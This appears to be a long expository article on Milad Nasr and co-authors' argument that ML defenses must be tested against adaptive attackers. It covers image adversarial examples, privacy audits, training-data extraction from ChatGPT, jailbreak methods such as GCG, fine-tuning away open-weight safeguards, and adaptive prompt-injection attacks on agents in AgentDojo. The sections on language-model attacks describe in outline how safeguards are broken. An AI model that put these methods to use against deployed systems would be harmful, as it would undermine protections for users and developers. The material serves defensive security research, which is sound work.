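# Milad Nasr on testing security defenses against adaptive attackers

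## Where the demand for adaptive attackers came from, up to 2020

Milad Nasr, a machine-learning security researcher, holds with various co-authors that beating a fixed list of known attacks is poor evidence that a defense works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that a defense should instead be judged by how well it withstands attackers who know its design, change their approach to get around it and have plenty of computing power.

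According to his student page, Nasr studied computer engineering at Isfahan University of Technology in Iran and began graduate work under Amir Houmansadr at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2015. After his doctorate he went to Google DeepMind. A seminar schedule from UMass Amherst AI Security still lists him at Google in April 2025. The paper quoted above, whose attacks got past twelve defenses for language models later that year, lists him at OpenAI, and MATS, a mentoring program for AI safety research, lists him as a research scientist there.

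Nasr did not start the argument for testing defenses against adaptive attackers. His early papers, as listed on csauthors.net, deal mostly with getting around internet censorship, analyzing network traffic and the privacy of training data. He did not co-write any of the three studies, from 2017, 2018 and 2020, that did much to make adaptive testing the norm for image classifiers. Nicholas Carlini, now his frequent co-author, worked on all three. Nasr took up image defenses later. ML Anthology lists him as a co-author of AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark of whether AI systems can break such defenses on their own.

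### What a test of a defense measures

In this field, a defense is a change to a model, or to the system around it, meant to stop a specified kind of attack. The threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, points out that without a threat model, a claim of security is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. It is trivially easy if the attacker may do anything, because the attacker can then rewrite the model. Attacks must also stay within the threat model. If the designers claim to resist changes up to a certain size, a larger change that succeeds may be worth knowing about, but it does not break the defense.

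A static attack is a fixed set of attack inputs that someone assembled before the defense existed or without considering it. An adaptive attack is one that someone designs or adjusts for the specific defense, usually by trying something, observing the result and revising. The attack success rate is the share of either test cases or attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal, and it can matter a great deal which of the two is counted.

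Suppose a hypothetical filter blocks 99 of 100 known attacks, so its static attack success rate is 1%. An attacker then writes 100 new variants, each with an independent 2% chance of passing. The probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. This per-attacker rate matters more than the 2% per-attempt rate when an attacker needs only one success, which is often the case.

That attacker also learns nothing from a hundred refusals. If an attacker can learn from the refusals which phrasings trip the filter, and this raises the chance of success per try to 10%, then twenty tries give about the same odds (1 − 0.9^20 is roughly 88%). This calculation assumes that the tries are independent. If every variant fails for the same reason, the hundredth will probably fail too. The 1% score on the old list doesn't show which of these cases applies.

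### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers settled how much to assume an attacker knows long before anyone built a neural network. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands, so only the key has to stay secret.

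Kerckhoffs's rule requires designers to work as though the enemy already had the design, but it doesn't require anyone to publish it. The rule is practical because a secret is more likely to leak when more people know it, and an army can change a leaked key far more cheaply than it can replace a leaked cipher and all the equipment that uses it.

Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning. They assume the attacker knows how the defense works, and they let the defender keep secret only what is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Randomness drawn anew for each input qualifies, but a single random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. White-box access means full knowledge of the model and its parameters, while black-box access means the attacker can at most send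 queries and see answers. Many real attackers have only black-box access. Testing against a white-box attacker covers them too, but testing against a black-box attacker does not cover white-box attackers.

Random testing is also no substitute for an attacker. In an example from the same guide, a system fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker with some idea where to look may find one in an afternoon.

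### Ten detectors and nine defenses

Machine-learning researchers learned all this again on images. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The usual way to make one relies on the loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. The gradient of the loss gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that would raise it. The attacker nudges the pixels that way, trims any change that exceeds the permitted budget ε, and repeats:

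x_next = Proj(x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)))

Here x is the current image, y is its true label, L is the loss, α is the step size, and Proj is the trimming step. This is the version of projected gradient descent that limits how much each pixel can change. A common limit for small color photographs is ε = 8/255, or about 3% of a pixel's range.

By 2017 attempts to make classifiers label adversarial images correctly had mostly failed, and some researchers had turned to detecting and rejecting them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. They considered an attacker who didn't know a detector was there, one who knew its type but not its parameters, and one who knew everything. Six of the ten did significantly worse than their designers believed even against the first attacker, who only used a stronger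 attack than the original tests had. The attacker with full knowledge got past all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

Two of the detectors show how much static and adaptive testing can differ. Their designers had generated adversarial images against an ordinary classifier and trained a network to recognize them. On handwritten digits, this caught about 98% of new images from the same attack on the same undefended classifier. Carlini and Wagner then ran the attack against the classifier and detector together, and it succeeded every time. For one of the two detectors, the average distortion the attack needed rose 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. An attacker who lacked the parameters and trained a copy on separate data still succeeded 98% of the time.

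Another detector relied on a real statistical difference between natural and adversarial images of digits. The difference came from the blank border around each digit, where pixels are almost always exactly zero in natural images but usually not in adversarial ones. It disappeared on color photographs.

The adaptive attacks took some work, and I think this is the easiest part of the study to miss.

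One detector switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the answer varies. It caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first attack. They found that their objective was badly scaled for gradient search, rewrote it, and reached 98% success. If they had stopped at the first attack, the detector would have looked fairly effective. It was the best of the ten detectors, and on color photographs it forced the attacker to use about five times as much distortion, though people still could not see it.

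A defense can also look strong because it stops the attacker's search from finding adversarial examples that still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses presented at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, with claims of white-box robustness but no mathematical proof. Seven depended on hiding the gradient. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly, each within its own threat model.

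Designers had hidden the gradient in several ways, often without meaning to. Some put a rounding step in front of the classifier, which made the gradient zero or undefined. The attack runs the real defense forwards but replaces the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient backwards. Others added randomness, which makes any single gradient misleading, so the attack averages gradients over many random draws. A few ran the image through a long optimization loop, which makes gradients vanish or explode. The attack avoids this with a change of variables or a smooth approximation.

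Researchers proposing one randomized defense had dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible", but an attack that averaged over the randomness reduced the defense's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms that a reader can check for. The attack's search has probably got stuck if a one-step attack beats a many-step one, if an attacker without access to the model beats one with full access, or if an attack fails even when it may change the image without limit.

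### Why training against a live search held up better

Both of the defenses that did not hide their gradients used adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. The method is about as old as modern work on adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained with a fast attack that takes one step along the sign of the gradient. They already noted one weakness of this training, which is that it does not account for how the attacker will respond when the model's parameters change.

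A fixed set of attack images has that problem in its worst form. The images exploit the weak spots of whichever model they came from. Training then changes the model, the weak spots move, and the images stay put. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead ran a search at every stage of training. They chose the model's weights θ to solve

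min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where δ is any change within the budget. The inner maximum is the attacker, who looks for the worst change against the current weights. The outer minimum is the defender, who adjusts the weights to cope with it. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so projected gradient descent stands in for it.

The search for adversarial examples has to be a good one. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) studied large image classifiers that had trained against one-step attacks. The models remained vulnerable even though they trained on fresh attacks at each stage. Training had made the loss curve sharply around each image, so a single gradient step pointed the wrong way and the one-step attack became weak. One such model made errors on 26.6% of images when the attacker computed the one-step attack on the model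 itself, and on 36.3% when the attacker computed it on a different, undefended model. An attack that works better with less information about the model is one of the symptoms on Athalye and colleagues' list.

Their remedy was to add attack images from other, already trained models, which the model in training could not weaken. Training on these static attacks helped against black-box attackers, and one of the resulting models won the opening round of a 2017 defense competition. But Madry and colleagues objected that training on attacks taken from similar networks does not protect against a white-box attacker, who can reliably find new examples by gradient search.

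The 2018 study allows a rough comparison of the two defenses that survived it. Athalye and colleagues could not push Madry's model below its claimed accuracy, and it kept 47% at ε = 0.031. The other defense, cascade adversarial training, used attack images prepared in advance on an earlier model, together with one-step attacks. Its authors had tested it honestly and claimed only 16% accuracy at ε = 0.015, where Madry's approach kept more than 70%. The two methods differ in other respects as well, so the fixed images don't explain the whole gap. Even at 47% accuracy, the attacker still succeeds more than half the time. Adversarial training was also hard to scale to large image collections, and training against one measure of distortion gave only limited protection under another.

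### Thirteen defenses that had mostly faced adaptive tests

In response to this criticism, more designers tried adaptive attacks on their own defenses. The share who did so rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Even so, when Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses from leading conferences, chosen to cover different ideas, they cut the accuracy of every one substantially below what its designers had reported, though not always to zero. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defenses replied and confirmed the results.

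The original tests were often weak because the designers had reused an attack that broke some earlier defense, without working out what the new one required. Others had built attacks too complicated to work. One detector's designers combined four goals into a single objective, and gradient search could hardly satisfy them all at once. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a confidently misclassified image and moved it gradually back towards the original until it passed both of the detector's checks. This attack reduced accuracy on small color photographs to zero, with no detections.

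A poor attack can undermine training as well as testing, as happened with a defense called k-Winners-Take-All. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which by design makes the loss so jagged that its gradient is useless to an attacker. Its designers reported 13.1% accuracy under attack, or 50.0% with adversarial training added. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the gradient by averaging over 20,000 random points around each image, and accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and 0.16% with it. Adversarial training alone does far better. When combined with k-Winners-Take-All, the attack used in training relied on the same useless gradient as the attack used in testing, so the model learned almost nothing from it.

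None of this produces a standard attack that everyone can run. Tramèr and colleagues observe that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but is still not robust. AutoAttack, the best automated tool of the time, was tested on four of the same thirteen defenses. On two of them it succeeded only partly, while the hand-made attacks succeeded completely.

It is also hard to know when to stop looking for a better attack. One of the thirteen defenses, a set of adversarially trained detectors, had been evaluated carefully, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to hold. They found that its designers' attack tried to fool every detector when it needed to fool only one. A better objective cut accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in the other. More steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. They thought a much better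 attack was unlikely, partly because the defense was simple and showed no sign of hidden gradients, but they could not rule one out without a proof.

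## Privacy defenses, 2018 to 2025: measured protection depends on the attacker

Nasr first worked on adaptive attackers as a defender against membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a given record was in a model's training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. For example, learning that someone's record helped train a hospital's model reveals that they were a patient there. The attack is possible because models tend to be more confident about records they trained on than about new ones.

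### A defense trained against its own attacker

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, warned that a defense built around one particular attack would eventually fail, because attackers adapt to whatever model they face. "The adversary always has the upper hand," they wrote. Their answer was to put an attacker into the training process:

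min over f of [ L(f) + λ · max over h of G(f, h) ]

Here f is the classifier and L is its loss on the training data. The attacker h is another neural network that estimates the probability that a record was in the training data, given the record, its label and the classifier's output. G measures how well h does, and λ sets how much weight G gets in the classifier's training. Training alternates between improving the attacker and adjusting the classifier to predict well while misleading that attacker. Madry's adversarial training has the same structure, but its attacker changes pixels instead of guessing membership.

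The defense reduced the attack's accuracy almost to the 50% expected from guessing when there are equal numbers of members and non-members. The attack's accuracy fell from 67.6% to 51.6% on a set of shopping records and from 63% to 51.0% on hospital discharge records. The classifier's own accuracy on new records fell by about four percentage points in each case. Nasr and his co-authors also argued mathematically that at the equilibrium of this game even the best attacker can only guess. But that argument needs h to be the best possible attacker, and in the experiments h was one neural network of a fixed design.

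Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, tried simpler attacks. One guesses "member" whenever the classifier's confidence in the correct label passes a threshold set separately for each class. The attacker sets these thresholds using a shadow model, an imitation of the target trained on similar data with the same defense applied. The best of these attacks were right 59.5% of the time on the defended shopping model and 58.6% on the hospital model, against about 67% without the defense. The defense therefore removed roughly half of the attacker's advantage over guessing, although in the original test it had appeared to remove nearly all of it.

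An even cruder attack guesses "member" whenever the classifier is correct. The defended shopping model correctly classified 92.7% of its training records and 76.6% of new ones, so on an equal mix of the two, this rule is right for (92.7 + 23.4)/2, or about 58%, of records. Song and Mittal also found that the defense did no better than stopping an ordinary model's training early, at about the same accuracy. That suggests most of the protection came from less overfitting, and little from training against the simulated attacker.

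Song and Mittal had a similar result for MemGuard, a defense by other researchers that adds noise to a model's confidence scores. Its designers had reported attack accuracies of 50.1% and 50.3% on two datasets, but Song and Mittal got 69.1% and 74.2%. The attack that only checks whether the predicted label is right did exactly as well with MemGuard as without it, because MemGuard never changes that label. The designers had tested six attacks. They used four without adapting them to the defense, and for the other two they assumed an attacker who knew there was noise but not how MemGuard chose it.

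### How a privacy audit works

All of this concerns defenses without a proof. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what an algorithm outputs. A training procedure M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a small probability that the limit fails. To turn this into a limit on attackers, let D be the dataset that contains the record, and let S be every outcome that would make a particular attacker answer "member". The probability on the left is then the attacker's true positive rate (TPR), the share of members the attacker correctly identifies. The probability on the right is the false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members the attacker wrongly accuses. So every attacker must satisfy

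TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

A privacy audit uses this in reverse. The auditor attacks the training procedure, measures both rates, and concludes that ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

Suppose δ is close to zero and a weak attack flags 10% of members and 5% of non-members. Then ε must be at least ln 2, or 0.69. A stronger attack on the same system flags 50% of members and 1% of non-members, which raises this lower bound to ln 50, or 3.9, even though the system leaks no more than before.

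The number of trials also limits what an audit can prove. If an attacker makes no mistakes in 1,000 trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.37% at 95% confidence, so the audit can't prove a privacy loss above ln(0.9963/0.0037), or about 5.6, however badly the system leaks.

### Six attackers against one guarantee

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each training step, it clips each record's gradient to a maximum length to limit that record's influence on the model, then adds random noise. The proof of its privacy guarantee assumes an attacker who can see every intermediate version of the model and insert gradients directly, but most real attackers can do neither.

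In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) built six attackers of increasing power to measure how much these assumptions matter. In each trial, one algorithm prepares two datasets that differ in one record, a trainer secretly picks one and trains a model on it, and a second algorithm guesses which dataset was used.

The weakest attacker adds an ordinary record and sees only the finished model's outputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs, with a proven ε of 4, this attacker had a true positive rate of 1.7% and a false positive rate of 0.2%. Those rates would give an ε of about 2.1, but because they come from a handful of successes in 1,000 trials, the audit proved an ε of only 0.31 after allowing for chance.

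A record designed to stand out leaked more. Seeing all the intermediate models added surprisingly little until the attacker could also choose a new record at every step. On the shopping data, with a proven ε of 2, choosing new records raised the measured ε from 0.25 to 0.37. The next attacker inserted gradients directly, which participants can do in federated learning, where many parties train a shared model by sending in updates. The strongest attacker also controlled the rest of the dataset and set the learning rate to zero, so that nothing else would disturb the signal. With a proven ε of 4, this attacker measured 3.6.

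Nobody would train a useful model that way, but the guarantee covers this case too. The proven bound is therefore almost tight in the worst case, and a better proof can't lower ε for the same algorithm without assuming a weaker attacker. This mattered in practice because some researchers had trained models with an ε as high as 100,000, hoping that the real privacy was much better than the proven privacy. Carlini, who had argued that this might be safe, co-authored the paper that rejects it as a general rule.

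On ordinary datasets, a large gap remained between proven and measured ε. With a proven ε of 8 on CIFAR-10, even the attacker who inserted gradients measured less than 1. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) raised this to between 5.8 and 7.1, depending on the statistical method. The attacker still saw every step and inserted gradients, but the audit used its observations more efficiently. Earlier audits had to observe very rare events, because ε and δ describe those events. The noise in DP-SGD is known to follow a bell curve, so an auditor can estimate the curve from common outcomes and calculate the probability of rare ones. In one comparison, 1,000 observations gave a tight estimate, while the older method needed 100 million. Because each training step supplies observations, two training runs were enough, instead of the thousands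 used in earlier audits.

When the attacker could only plant a record before training and look at the finished model afterwards, the measured ε on CIFAR-10 was about 1.6, compared with the same proven ε of 8. It was much lower with other data or model designs. This part of the study used 2,000 trained models.

### What a gap can mean

If an audit measures more leakage than the proof allows, either the proof or the code is wrong, barring a statistical fluke. *Tight Auditing* tested this with deliberately broken versions of DP-SGD, each with a stated ε of 1.27. One clipped the gradients after averaging them instead of before. Every audit method detected a violation, but the older ones put ε below 10, which could be mistaken for some remaining privacy, while the new one put it above 35. Another version added too little noise. The new audit detected this when the true ε was 1.57, while the older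 ones still missed it at 2.17. An audit of single steps can miss other bugs, such as a biased choice of which records go into each batch.

If the measured value is close to the proven one, the proof can hardly be improved for that kind of attacker.

A measured value far below the proven one is harder to interpret. The attack may be weak, the trials may be too few, or the proof may allow for attackers who could not exist in this setting, and the audit result alone can't show which. Some of the gap for attackers who see only the finished model came from weak attacks. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, measured an ε of 4.96 on the full CIFAR-10 dataset and 6.48 on handwritten digits, where the proven ε was 10. They chose the worst possible starting weights for the model, which the proof permits because it holds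 for any starting weights. An outsider would rarely get to choose those weights, so some of the gap may still be real protection.

### Averages and the most exposed records

Auditors try to plant the record that will be easiest to detect, called a canary. Tests of defenses without a proof, including those that produced the 51% figures in 2018, have mostly averaged over all records. An attacker can score 51% by doing slightly better than chance on every record, or by being certain about 2% of the records and guessing at random on the rest. The second case is much worse for the people whose records are in that 2%.

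For this reason, Carlini, Chien, Nasr, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, asked researchers to report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower. Most earlier attacks did poorly by this measure. Their own attack, LiRA, was ten times as powerful at low false positive rates. LiRA trains many shadow models, some with the record in question and some without, fits a bell curve to each set of scores, and checks which curve better explains the real model's score.

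Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) argue in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that this measure still hides leaks about individuals, because it counts successes across a whole dataset. They imagine a "defense" that reveals only whether one particular person's record is in the data. That person has no privacy, but the defense passes the test if the dataset is large enough.

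Real models also expose some records far more than others. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, to calculate the attack's success for each image. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate was 4% across the dataset and 99.9% for the most exposed image. The most exposed images were usually mislabeled or odd, such as people labeled "truck" or a boat on land.

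Training 20,000 models for every defense would be impractical, so they planted 500 canaries that imitated the most exposed records and trained 64 models per defense. They tested five defenses this way, changing the attack or the canaries where a defense's design required it. The true positive rate was between 2 and more than 50 times higher than in a test on random images.

A defense called HAMP, for example, scrambles the model's confidence scores but preserves the ranking of the labels. The standard attack found only 2.1% of members. An attack that used only the predicted labels, on 18 slightly altered copies of each image, found almost three times as many, even before the switch to canaries. SELENA trains its final model on each record using only predictions from models that never saw that record. Its designers proved that this leaks nothing if the attacker queries only that record. But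 a mislabeled image can influence the predictions for a near-duplicate, and the wrong label then reaches the final model through the near-duplicate. The attack found 13.8% of mislabeled canaries, and 52.7% when the canaries had near-duplicates. A third method trains its final model only on synthetic images. It looked like the most private of the five defenses on average, but it was the second-worst with canaries, with 72.2% of them found.

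Aerni and colleagues then tuned DP-SGD for accuracy, adding so little noise that the proven ε was in the thousands or, in one version, above 100 million. Such a guarantee is meaningless, but on the one dataset compared, the models still leaked at least 5.5 times less than the other defenses of similar accuracy. Two of the five other defenses were slightly more accurate, and DP-SGD also protected poorly when tuned to about that accuracy. Without a meaningful guarantee, the evidence for DP-SGD comes from the attacks people have tried, as it does for the other five defenses.

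### Canaries in language models

Developers of large language models have tested for memorization by planting canaries made of random tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and concluded that their models memorize little. Other researchers, however, were extracting real training text from such models. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (2025), Panda, Tang and colleagues, including Nasr, attribute the conflicting results to the text each group examined. Extraction finds whatever the model memorized best, and random canaries are not necessarily the kind of text it memorizes best.

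Panda and colleagues made canaries from ordinary text followed by a single unusual token, such as one very rare in the training data. They used 1,000 of these in a dataset of 36 million tokens. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, the attack found 49.6% of the canaries at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 4.2% for earlier canaries. The attack was the simplest available, a threshold on the model's loss, so the improvement came from the canaries.

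Panda and colleagues also audited a language model trained with a proven ε of 4, and measured about 1. The attacker could not train shadow models, insert gradients or see intermediate versions of the model. They believe this was the first audit of language-model training to prove anything useful under those limits. The result shows that the model leaks some information, but a developer can't assume that the model is more private than the proven ε of 4 guarantees.

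Large models are too expensive to train repeatedly, so auditors plant many canaries in one run, where the canaries interfere with each other. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) describes how to choose canaries that interfere less, but its audits still prove less than audits with many runs. The best canary also depends on what the auditor wants to learn. According to *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), strange canaries give a better idea of the worst case, while canaries that resemble the private data may better reassure users about data like theirs.

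### Getting training data out of ChatGPT

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues went beyond membership inference and recovered the training data itself. They studied what an attacker can extract efficiently by querying a model, without prior knowledge of the training data. Using existing methods, an attacker could extract gigabytes of training data from open models such as Pythia and GPT-Neo.

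Extracting training data from ChatGPT required a new attack because OpenAI had further trained the model to behave as a helpful chatbot, and in that role it seldom repeated training data. Nasr and colleagues developed a "divergence attack" that made the model drop its chatbot style and produce training data at 150 times its normal rate.

A difference of that size can easily determine whether a test finds a leak. Suppose a chatbot repeats training data in one of every 10,000 ordinary answers. A tester who reads 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of seeing no leak. At 150 times that rate, the same number of answers would contain about 15 leaks.

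Extraction is also more convincing evidence than membership inference of what a commercial model was trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) points out that outsiders don't know what data such a model was trained on or how the developer sampled it, so they can't estimate a membership attack's false positive rate. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word, it is much harder to argue that the passage wasn't in its training data.

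Nasr and colleagues conclude that the alignment methods of the time, which train a model to behave as its developer wants, did not eliminate memorization. The chatbot training had changed what ChatGPT usually wrote, but the memorized text was still in the model. A filter against this one attack would therefore leave the text in the model, where another attack could extract it.

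## Language model defenses, 2023 to 2025: twelve defenses tested again

Gradient search worked much less well on text than on images, because a text token, unlike a pixel, can't be changed by a small amount. Chatbots could therefore look robust simply because the available attacks were weak.

### A test with a known answer

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested whether chatbots trained to be harmless stay harmless when someone searches for an input that breaks them. They used two existing text attacks, ARCA and GBDA. An attack succeeded if it made the model produce a chosen toxic phrase by changing up to 30 tokens of a user's message. Against Vicuna, an open chatbot trained to avoid such output, ARCA succeeded in at most 8% of cases and GBDA in at most 1%.

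To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, Carlini and his co-authors built test cases that they knew had a solution. They took snippets of text from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token sequences in front of each, and recorded what GPT-2, a small older model, wrote next. After "Barack", for example, a model almost always writes "Obama", but putting certain unusual sequences in front makes it write something else. They chose as the target a continuation that came up about once in a million sequences, and the attack had to find any sequence that produced it. Brute force had already found one, so if the attack failed, it was too weak.

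ARCA solved 11.1% of these cases and GBDA 3.1%. When the attacks could change ten times as many tokens, the figures rose only to 30.6% and 9.5%.

Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to be robust or breakable, and uses an attack that breaks 11.1% of breakable models. If the attack fails, the probability that the model is robust rises from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.889), or about 53%. If the attack broke 99% of breakable models, the same failure would raise the probability to 99%. The 11.1% comes from artificial targets on GPT-2, so the true figure for Vicuna may differ, but Carlini and colleagues expected chatbots like Vicuna to be harder to attack.

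Carlini and his co-authors also attacked chatbots that accept images, because an attacker can adjust pixels smoothly, unlike words. The attack worked every time on every model they tried. These models turn images into the same kind of internal vectors as text, so the result showed that harmful inputs existed as vectors, although there might be no text that corresponded to them. They conjectured that a better text attack would find harmful inputs written as text.

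*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which Nasr also co-wrote, appeared the next month and introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG uses gradients only to suggest which tokens to swap, then tries the swaps on the model and keeps the best. It succeeded on nearly all test cases for Vicuna-7B. The two papers set different targets, so their success rates aren't directly comparable, but ARCA's failures were clearly weak evidence that Vicuna was robust.

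### Five runs instead of one

A strong attack can still give a misleading result if the tester runs it only once. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which Nasr and Carlini co-authored, tested safeguards for models whose weights anyone can download. Anyone who downloads such a model can fine-tune it, or train it further, and a few steps are often enough to remove its refusals.

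Two research groups had proposed safeguards that they said would survive fine-tuning by an attacker. RepNoise pushes the model's internal representations of harmful questions and answers towards random noise. Its designers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR scrambles the model's knowledge of weapons in a similar way, then trains the model to keep that protection through simulated fine-tuning attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes TAR as the first method to prove robust under the rigorous red-teaming considered in the paper.

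The RepNoise tests had always fed the attacker's training data to the model in the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and his co-authors shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run made the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one.

They also repeated three of the TAR designers' own attacks. The designers had reported that two failed completely and that the third raised the model's score to about 45% on a multiple-choice test of dangerous biology, where guessing gives 25%. For each attack, the best of five runs exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. In both cases the original results lay within the range of the reruns, so the designers had reported them accurately, but an attacker who can repeat an attack only needs the best run.

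Other small changes had similar effects:

- With a widely used training program in place of the RepNoise designers' own, the protected model was as vulnerable as the unprotected one.
- TAR made the first steps of fine-tuning unstable. Starting more gently, with 100 warm-up steps instead of 30, and lowering the learning rate afterwards made the attack work reliably.
- An early version of TAR scored 25% on the biology test in the official format. It scored above 45%, without any fine-tuning, when the testers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers.

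The second of these resembles the image defenses that hid their gradients. TAR seems to have obstructed the attacker's training while leaving the knowledge in place. Fine-tuning on text about the biology that TAR was meant to preserve brought back most of the knowledge it was meant to remove. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the harmful behavior. A later version of TAR no longer failed when the question format changed, but it became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

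Qi and colleagues also objected to how the TAR results were averaged. TAR's designers had tested 28 attacks, mostly variations on the same kind of fine-tuning, and reported the mean in their main table. Their own tests had already shown that LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs less computing power, largely broke TAR. But only two of the 28 attacks used LoRA, so the average hid the result that mattered most to an attacker.

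A comparison between defenses can still depend on a single run. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), RepNoise at first appeared to beat another defense, BECON, in two attack settings. In one of them, RepNoise did better with only the first of three random seeds. Its harmfulness scores were 9.6, 46.2 and 42.2, where lower is better, while BECON's stayed between 32.9 and 34.3.

### Four ways to run the same attack

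*The Attacker Moves Second* applied the same criticism to defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. In prompt injection, instructions from someone else, often in a web page or email that the model reads, override those of the developer or user. Nasr and colleagues argued that researchers were testing these defenses less well than others had tested image defenses a decade earlier. The image researchers at least had strong automated attacks and clear definitions of success. Designers of language-model defenses mostly used fixed lists of attack strings, or weak optimization methods that weren't adapted to the defense.

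The study, published in October 2025 and later accepted at USENIX Security 2026, tested twelve defenses. Most of their designers had reported attack success rates near zero. In the October version, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

In all of these attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes candidate inputs, scores how close each came to working, selects the most promising, and updates how it proposes new ones. The study used four versions of this loop.

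The gradient version was GCG, which needs access to the model's internals. It was the least used of the four, against only one defense.

In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model without safety training writes the attacks. It starts with the method section of the paper describing the defense. It sends a candidate attack to the defended system, receives the reply and a score, analyzes what went wrong and tries again, for five rounds. After 32 such sessions on each test case, training adjusts the attacking model's weights to make the more successful approaches more likely.

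The search version improves the attacking model's examples without changing its weights. A database holds earlier attempts, sorted to keep a variety of good ones rather than many copies of the best. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a selection of them, with the target's responses, and writes new variants. A second model rates each result from 1 to 10. With only a yes or no, the search could not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt and would become little better than random guessing.

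In the fourth version, people did all four steps themselves.

### Prompting: asking the model to be careful

Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks such as reading email or checking a calendar. Some of the material it reads contains an instruction from an attacker, and software checks whether the agent carried it out. AgentDojo comes with a static attack, which Nasr and colleagues compared with their search attack on 80 test cases. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the results were:

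| Defense | Static attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, to bring the model back to its task. Neither prevents the model from acting on what it reads. Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's action as a step needed to finish the user's own task, such as a notice that had to be sent before the agent could share a list of participants. Repeating the user's request does not help much if the model treats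 the attacker's action as part of that request.

The static results looked excellent with some models. On MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection, the static attack succeeded in 1% of cases with Spotlighting and 4% with Prompt Sandwiching, while the search attack succeeded in 99% with either defense.

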